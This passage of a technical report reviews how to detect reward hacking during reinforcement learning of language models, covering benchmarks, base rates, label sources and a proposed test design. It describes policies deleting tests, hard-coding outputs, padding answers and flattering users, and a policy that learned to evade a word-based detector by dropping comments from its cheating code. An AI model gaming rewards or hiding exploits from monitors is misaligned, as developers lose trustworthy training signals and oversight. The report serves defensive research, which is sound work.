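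A late alarm does more harm when quality falls quickly. The science run peaked near step 200 and had fallen to about 46% by step 600. If it declined steadily, an alarm 50 steps late would have meant a loss of about 3 points, and one 200 steps late a loss of about 11. The medical run peaked near step 240 and then lost less than one point per 100 steps.

None of the signals Yang and colleagues report is known to give advance warning of a decline. The training judge's grade kept rising throughout the medical run, so it gave no warning. They also track the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects, which averaged 40% late in the medical run. The reverse error never exceeded 3.1%, so when the training judge erred, it was almost always too generous. But computing either share requires the stronger judge, whose grades already show the decline.

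Two signals that take less compute are response length and the policy's next-word entropy. On the science task, average entropy was 0.295 in the ordinary run and 0.347 with dropout. The average covers steps 300 to 600, after the peak, so it can't show whether entropy fell before the gold reward did. The level of entropy is also a doubtful alarm, because a threshold between these two values would have failed to flag the dropout run, even though the stronger judge's grades fell by 16 to 18 points in the dropout runs.

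Even with the stronger judge, a decline can take many steps to detect. Suppose a developer compares two checkpoints on the same 1,000 medical prompts, and the change in grade has a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts. The average change then has a standard error of 0.63 points. At the medical run's rate of decline, the drop in average grade would reach two standard errors about 150 steps after the peak.

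### A judge that stayed calibrated

Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked whether a judge's scores stayed accurate as the policy changed. Their judge, a model with 26 billion parameters built by their own company, gives the probability that a response's final answer is correct. To calibrate it, they convert its raw probability $p$ with

$$r = \sigma\big(1.036\,\mathrm{logit}(p) - 0.556\big)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(p)$ is the log odds of $p$ and $\sigma$ turns log odds back into a probability. A raw probability of 0.9 becomes 0.85, and 0.5 becomes 0.36. They fitted the two constants on 1,024 labelled responses from other language models and then kept them fixed during training.

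They also checked each of the 25,600 training responses against the answer key, without using the result in the reward. Throughout the 100 steps, the judge's average score was 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. A standard judge built on the same underlying model was 0.09 to 0.13 too low. Calibration error was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for the standard one.

This kind of monitoring can be quite sensitive. The judge's typical error on a single response was about 0.28, so with 256 independent responses the average gap has a standard error of about 0.017. A change of 0.05 would be nearly three standard errors in a single training step. A rare exploit could still go unnoticed, because if one response in 100 were a wrong answer with a score near 1, the average gap would move by at most 0.01.

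The study could not measure lead time because the gold reward never fell. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% over 100 steps and did not drop at any checkpoint. The runs may also have been too short for exploits to develop. The gold reward peaked after 200 steps or more in Yang and colleagues' runs, although the models, tasks and learning rates differed. Agnihotri and Kapoor used one random seed for each reward and tested only maths.

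Their judge did become overconfident in a second experiment, on 1,758 problems that the starting model usually failed. Its average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. It judged 9% to 10% of the wrong answers correct throughout the run, so a monitor that tracked only changes during the run would have had little to flag. The error came from a change in the prompts, which fits the finding in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that many reward models do worse when the difficulty or subject of the questions shifts.

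The policy still improved by 1.9 points on the held-out problems, compared with 3.1 points when the answer key supplied the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor recommend recalibrating the judge on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems. They did not test this on maths, but recalibrating on 100 labelled programming answers reduced the judge's calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

### An outlier share that rises late

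Miao and colleagues found that the share of outliers in InfoRM's latent space stays low early in training and rises sharply later. With a standard reward model, the policy's win rate against the starting model, as judged by GPT-4, falls in the later stages too.

Miao and colleagues had no gold reward, and they say only that the outlier share rose and the win rate fell late in training, without giving step numbers in the text. It is therefore unclear from their account whether the outlier share rose before the win rate fell, at the same time or afterwards. They also note that the sharp rise in outlier share coincides with outliers appearing in the latent space, but this is true by definition, since the measure counts outliers.

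The share of responses the detector flags can rise sharply without a sudden change in the policy. Suppose the average representation moves at a constant speed along one of 128 dimensions, and the detector flags 1% of the starting model's responses.

| Distance moved, in standard deviations | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses flagged | 1% | 2% | 9% | 40% | 86% |

The share of flagged responses barely changes during the first quarter of the movement and then climbs steeply. A developer could detect this drift sooner from the average squared distance. After a movement of two standard deviations, a batch of 256 responses has an average squared distance about four standard errors above normal. The expected number of flagged responses in that batch has risen only from about 2.6 to 5, and an unchanged policy would produce five or more in about one batch in nine.

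The success of early stopping on this signal shows that the alarm can be useful, but not that it comes before the peak, because stopping late can still help. If the science run of Yang and colleagues declined steadily after its peak, stopping it 100 steps late would have lost about 5 points, compared with more than 21 for continuing to step 600. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement grows during reinforcement learning, but calculating its lead time also requires a gold reward curve for comparison.

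## How to test a detector meant to guard a reward model

A detector that guards a reward model should flag responses whose proxy reward is wrong, do so before the gold reward falls, and leave most improvements unflagged. Published detection scores rarely measure any of these directly.

### What AUROC on a shifted dataset leaves out

A detector can get a high AUROC on a shifted dataset by flagging inputs from the unfamiliar source, whether or not the reward model scores them wrongly.

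Suppose a trained policy writes 1,000 responses, of which 900 are improvements and 100 are exploits, and all of them look different from the reference data. A detector that flags all 1,000 and none of the reference data has an AUROC of 1, but it doesn't help the developer find the exploits.

AUROC also doesn't measure how early a detector gives warning. As in the drift example, a detector can do well on the final policy's responses even if it gave no early warning.

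### Rare exploits and false alarms

Suppose a policy writes 10,000 responses and 100 of them are exploits. A detector that catches 80% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of the rest raises 80 correct flags and 495 false ones, so only 14% of its flags are correct. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, its AUROC is 0.96, which most researchers would call excellent.

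In general, if a share $q$ of responses are exploits and the detector flags a share $t$ of exploits and $f$ of other responses, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{tq}{tq+f(1-q)}$$

The table keeps $t$ at 80% and varies the other two.

| Exploits among 10,000 responses | Flags that are right, $f$ = 5% | Flags that are right, $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 7% |
| 100 | 14% | 45% |
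| 1,000 | 64% | 90% |

The flags are least reliable early in training, when exploits are rare and a warning would be most useful. They can still save human effort. A reviewer who reads all 575 flagged responses finds 80 exploits, while 575 random responses would contain about six. But a developer who automatically discards flagged responses throws away six sound ones for every exploit.

An average false alarm rate also doesn't show which sound responses the detector flags. Suppose 2,000 of the 9,900 sound responses are improvements unlike anything in the reference data. A detector that flags 400 of those and 95 of the other 7,900 has the same 5% false alarm rate, but it removes a fifth of the improvements.

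The share of exploits is much higher among the highest-scoring responses. Among responses with a proxy reward above 0.85, Beigi and colleagues found 74 exploits and 32 genuine responses for sycophancy, 109 and 10 for excessive length, and 303 and 2 for test gaming. A detector that flagged every response in the test-gaming sample would be right 99% of the time. A tester therefore has to report the share of exploits at the point where the detector will operate, such as after best-of-N selection.

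### An early test on whole policies

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sets up a test close to the definition of success above. The test is whether a detector can flag when the true reward starts to drop, with few false alarms in harmless cases. The agents were small networks in simulations, not language models.

In one simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars merging onto a motorway. The true goal included short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge smoothly, but larger ones learned to stop their own cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average commute time, because the stopped cars never arrived. In several tasks the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so watching the trend in smaller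 networks would have given little warning.

For their benchmark, Polynomaly, Pan and colleagues trained 74 policies of different sizes on five tasks. One author labelled each policy acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, leaving out ambiguous cases, and judged 38 problematic. The detector compares each policy with a *trusted policy*, a small or medium-sized one that people have verified as acceptable. At regular steps, it measures the distance between the probabilities that the two policies give to each action in the same situation. It then takes either the mean or the range of these distances.

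The table gives AUROCs for two measures of distance, the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Hellinger distance.

| Task and flaw in the proxy | Problematic policies | Mean Jensen-Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Merging, only part of the road monitored | 9 of 16 | 0.746 | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Merging, speed in place of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.527 | 0.554 | 0.714 |
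| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.889 | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic response, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.452 | 0.595 | 0.881 |

Every detector scored below 0.6 on at least one task, and the best one varied by task. In the epidemic simulation, the problematic behaviour was imposing restrictions before any visible signs of infection. Such a policy may differ sharply from the trusted one at a few moments and hardly at all otherwise, which would explain why the range worked and the mean did not.

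These figures rest on very few policies. Six problematic and seven acceptable policies make 42 pairs, so the score of 0.452 means the detector ordered 19 pairs correctly, and each pair changes the score by more than 0.02. Pan and colleagues also report the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at any threshold. For the first task, it is 0.824 for all three detectors, the same as for a rule that flags all ten policies.

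The test labels policies by their true reward, and it penalises a detector for flagging a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better. Both features are worth keeping. But half the policies in the test are problematic, which is far from the base rate in a real run. Each policy is also classified only once, so the test can't measure how early the detector would raise an alarm. Pan and colleagues also warn that if a detector is used in training, the policy will be optimised against it.

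### Benchmarks for exploits by language models

Recent benchmarks use language models as both the policy and the detector. Most cover coding agents, which write code, run tests and revise their work over many turns. The detector reads the record of this work, called a trajectory.

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, took up the anomaly-detection approach of Pan and colleagues. Their benchmark, TRACE, has 517 trajectories, of which 249 are benign and the rest cover 54 types of exploit. A language model wrote the trajectories and three software engineers checked them. A detector sees either one trajectory or a group of up to ten, as a training run would produce for one task.

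The best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 45% on single trajectories and 63% in the group setting. Random guessing would get about 50% on this set. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations but missed most exploits. All models did better when a larger share of the group was benign. They often named the type of exploit correctly when it involved altered tests, but seldom when recognising it required understanding what the user wanted. The models often treated the user's acceptance of a result as proof that nothing was wrong.

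Those models are now several generations old, and the set-up may also have contributed to the low scores. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested other models on the same 517 trajectories in *RH-Detect*. Their figures imply that Qwen 3.5 Flash, a low-cost model, classified at least 64% of the trajectories correctly when it judged them one at a time.

Quan and colleagues combined eleven public datasets into one benchmark of 92,761 rows. Their main test uses 5,021 responses and trajectories, roughly half of them exploits, from six of the datasets. The table shows the five models they tested on all six. MALT is a set of agent trajectories from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

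| Detector | AUROC, all sources pooled | False alarm rate | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

The four stronger models lost 11 to 16 points on MALT and TRACE, which contain long trajectories with tool use. Quan and colleagues caution that length, format, exploit type and labelling method all differ between the two groups of sources, so the cause of the drop is unclear.

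Even Gemini, the detector with the fewest false alarms, would be wrong in most of its flags if exploits were rare. If exactly half the test items are exploits, its overall accuracy of 93.4% implies that it catches about 89% of them. At that rate, if one response in 100 contained an exploit, only about 29% of its flags would be right.

They also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, as a detector. On new examples from the sources it had trained on, its AUROC was 0.997. When they held out each source in turn and tested on it, the average AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.859 without fine-tuning. On one source, School of Reward Hacks, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.729. So most of the apparent gain came from recognising familiar sources.

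### Attempts, successes and honest mistakes

A benchmark also has to define what counts as a positive. For *HackTrace*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding trajectories from Qwen3-8B and labelled each for attempts and successes. A trajectory is an *attempt* if the final files show a shortcut, such as a deleted test or a hard-coded output. It is a *success* if it also passes the visible tests and fails a hidden set.

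The choice of training label strongly affected how well detectors found attempts to cheat. On problems where the agent could edit the tests, detectors trained to recognise attempts had an AUROC of 0.962 to 0.998, while those trained to recognise successes had an AUROC of only 0.133 to 0.650. Failed attempts greatly outnumbered successful ones, so most of the cheating in the second group's training data was labelled "clean".

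By this report's definition, a failed attempt to exploit the reward model isn't wrongly scored, because it earns the low reward it deserves. But failed attempts can show that a policy has begun looking for exploits before it finds one that works, so a test should count them as well as wrongly scored outputs.

Neither label covers every wrong reward. After Jiang and colleagues trained policies with a penalty for cheating, honest solutions that passed the visible tests made up 27% to 32% of attempts, but those that also passed the hidden tests made up only 16% to 17%. Between a third and a half of the honest solutions that passed the visible tests were wrong. A reward model can similarly give a high score to an honest mistake, and a benchmark of exploits would count that mistake as a negative.

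Two other choices in their design are useful for testing a reward guard. They compare honest and cheating trajectories on the same problem, so a detector can't score well just by recognising problems where cheating is likely. They also report recall at a fixed false alarm rate. Their best detector, which combines the agent's internal activity with features of the finished files, found 99% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. If one response in 100 contained an exploit, half of this detector's flags would be correct.

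They also tested what happens when a detector's score becomes part of the reward. At first, a simple classifier based on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.96 on the policy's own passing solutions. After 240 steps of training against it, the AUROC had fallen to 0.14, and 46% of passing solutions were cheating again. The policy had mostly stopped writing comments in its cheating code. A detector based on internal activity, which was not part of that reward, still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. When Jiang and colleagues used their own detector as a strong penalty, it kept cheating to between 1% and 5% of passing solutions, compared with 82% to 91% without a penalty. They did not test attacks designed to evade it, or measure how far in advance it can warn of a shortcut.

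### Where the gold labels come from

All of these results depend on labels that mark which responses are bad. Each source of labels has its own biases, and the most harmful are those it shares with the proxy.

| Source of labels | Main bias | When it shares errors with the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers | Ignores everything except the final result | If the policy can see or alter the check |
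| A larger reward model | Has the tastes of its training comparisons | If both models learned from the same annotators |
| Human labels | Confident, polished answers can mislead people | If the proxy learned from people with the same weaknesses |
| A language model with a list of known exploits | Misses kinds that are not on the list | If the proxy or the detector is a similar model |

*Checkable answers* are the easiest accurate labels to get, but they exist mainly for maths and code. Wang and colleagues point out that a checker gives the same reward to a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A developer who cares about the reasoning needs another source of labels for it.

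A larger reward model can score any response, which is why Gao and colleagues used one as their gold reward. But if it shares the proxy's errors, it can make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose a policy writes 100 exploits, 40 of which are padded answers that both reward models overrate. The larger model's labels then mark only the other 60 as exploits. A detector that flags all 100 appears to raise 40 false alarms, while one that misses only the 40 padded answers gets a perfect score.

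*Human labels* are closest to what developers want, but they are slow to collect, and people disagree about the subtler cases. The engineers who checked TRACE rejected about 19% of the generated trajectories, and they did so more often for subjective kinds of exploit. People who have unlimited time and can run the code or look up the facts will share fewer errors with a reward model than annotators who made quick comparisons.

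*A language-model judge* can label thousands of responses with a list of known exploits, as GPT-4 did for the InfoRM experiments. Its accuracy depends heavily on the evidence it receives. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model judged 40 trajectories from the task description, the transcript and the reported result. It was right 36% of the time, missed 65% of the exploits and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs. The transcript showed what the agent tried, but the judge needed the grader's code and records to tell whether the trick had affected the reward. Jiang and colleagues gave their judge the original and final tests and the hidden test results, and a human audit of 305 trajectories agreed with 97% of the final labels. The auditor had help from a language model, so the audit wasn't fully independent.

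Agreement between judges doesn't show that they are right. The three best models on TRACE agreed with one another on about 91% of cases, but all missed many exploits.

A detector can also score well by copying the judge that labelled the data. Some of the file features in Jiang and colleagues' simpler detectors were also available to that judge. The set Beigi and colleagues built has a related weakness. It contains 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high proxy rewards, so the reward alone can't separate them. But the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploits presumably came from trained policies. A detector could do well by telling the two sources apart, which is novelty detection again.

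### A test that a developer could run

The following design avoids most of these problems and needs only small models.

1. *Choose tasks with a hidden check.* Use maths problems with an answer key and programming problems with hidden tests. Train the policy on a learned reward model that never receives the answers, and record the check for every response without using it in the reward, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did. Add one open-ended task, and have people label a random sample of its responses, including ones that the detector passed.
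2. *Hold out types of exploit.* Choose reward models and tasks that produce at least four types, such as padding, agreeing with a user's mistake, confident wrong answers and gaming of visible tests. Build the detector and set its threshold using three types, test it on the fourth, and repeat until each type has been held out once.
3. *Vary the strength of optimisation.* Use best-of-N with N of 4, 64 and 1,000, and reinforcement learning with a strong, a medium and a weak KL penalty. The weakest penalty should let the gold reward rise and then fall, since otherwise there is no lead time to measure.
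4. *Use honest improvement as the negative class.* Train the same starting model with the answer key as its reward. Collect its correct answers to problems that the starting model usually got wrong, and report how many of them the detector flags.
5. *Add a run with random rewards.* In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments, random rewards raised accuracy by only 0.65 points, compared with 4.65 for their judge. An alarm in such a run is a response to the training process, since the reward offers nothing to learn or exploit.
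6. *Repeat the runs with the detector's score in the reward.* Compare its performance with what it achieved when it only monitored the policy.

For single responses, the developer should report the share of wrongly scored responses that the detector catches, the share of honest improvements it flags, and the share of exploits in the pool. If 1% of responses are exploits, about 10,000 responses per checkpoint are enough, because they include about 100 exploits, which gives a measured catch rate of 80% a standard error of four percentage points.

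Results should be reported separately for each type of exploit, because the types develop differently. When Beigi and colleagues compared proxy and true performance during training, the two diverged late for sycophancy, and earliest and most abruptly for test gaming. For excessive length, true performance peaked early and then declined gradually. An average lead time could therefore hide the fact that a detector always warns too late about test gaming.

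Lead time also means little without the false alarm rate. The table shows invented results for one detector at two thresholds, and for a rule that always raises an alarm at the first step. Each was tested on 20 runs in which the gold reward peaked at step 200 and then fell, and on 60 runs trained with the answer key.

| Rule | Bad runs with an alarm before the peak | Median lead time in those runs | Healthy runs with an alarm |
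|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm at step 1 | 20 of 20 | 199 steps | 60 of 60 |
| Loose threshold | 17 of 20 | 70 steps | 6 of 60 |
| Strict threshold | 9 of 20 | 15 steps | 0 of 60 |

A rule that always raises an alarm has the longest lead time but is useless, so a test also needs to measure false alarms on healthy runs. The number of healthy runs matters because zero alarms in 60 runs is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to about 5%, while zero in 20 is compatible with up to 14%.

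The base rate also matters for whole runs. If one run in ten goes wrong, the loose threshold would produce about nine early warnings and nine false alarms in 100 runs, so a developer who stopped at every alarm would be wrong about half the time. At the strict threshold, nearly every alarm would be right, but more than half of the bad runs would pass their peak without a warning.
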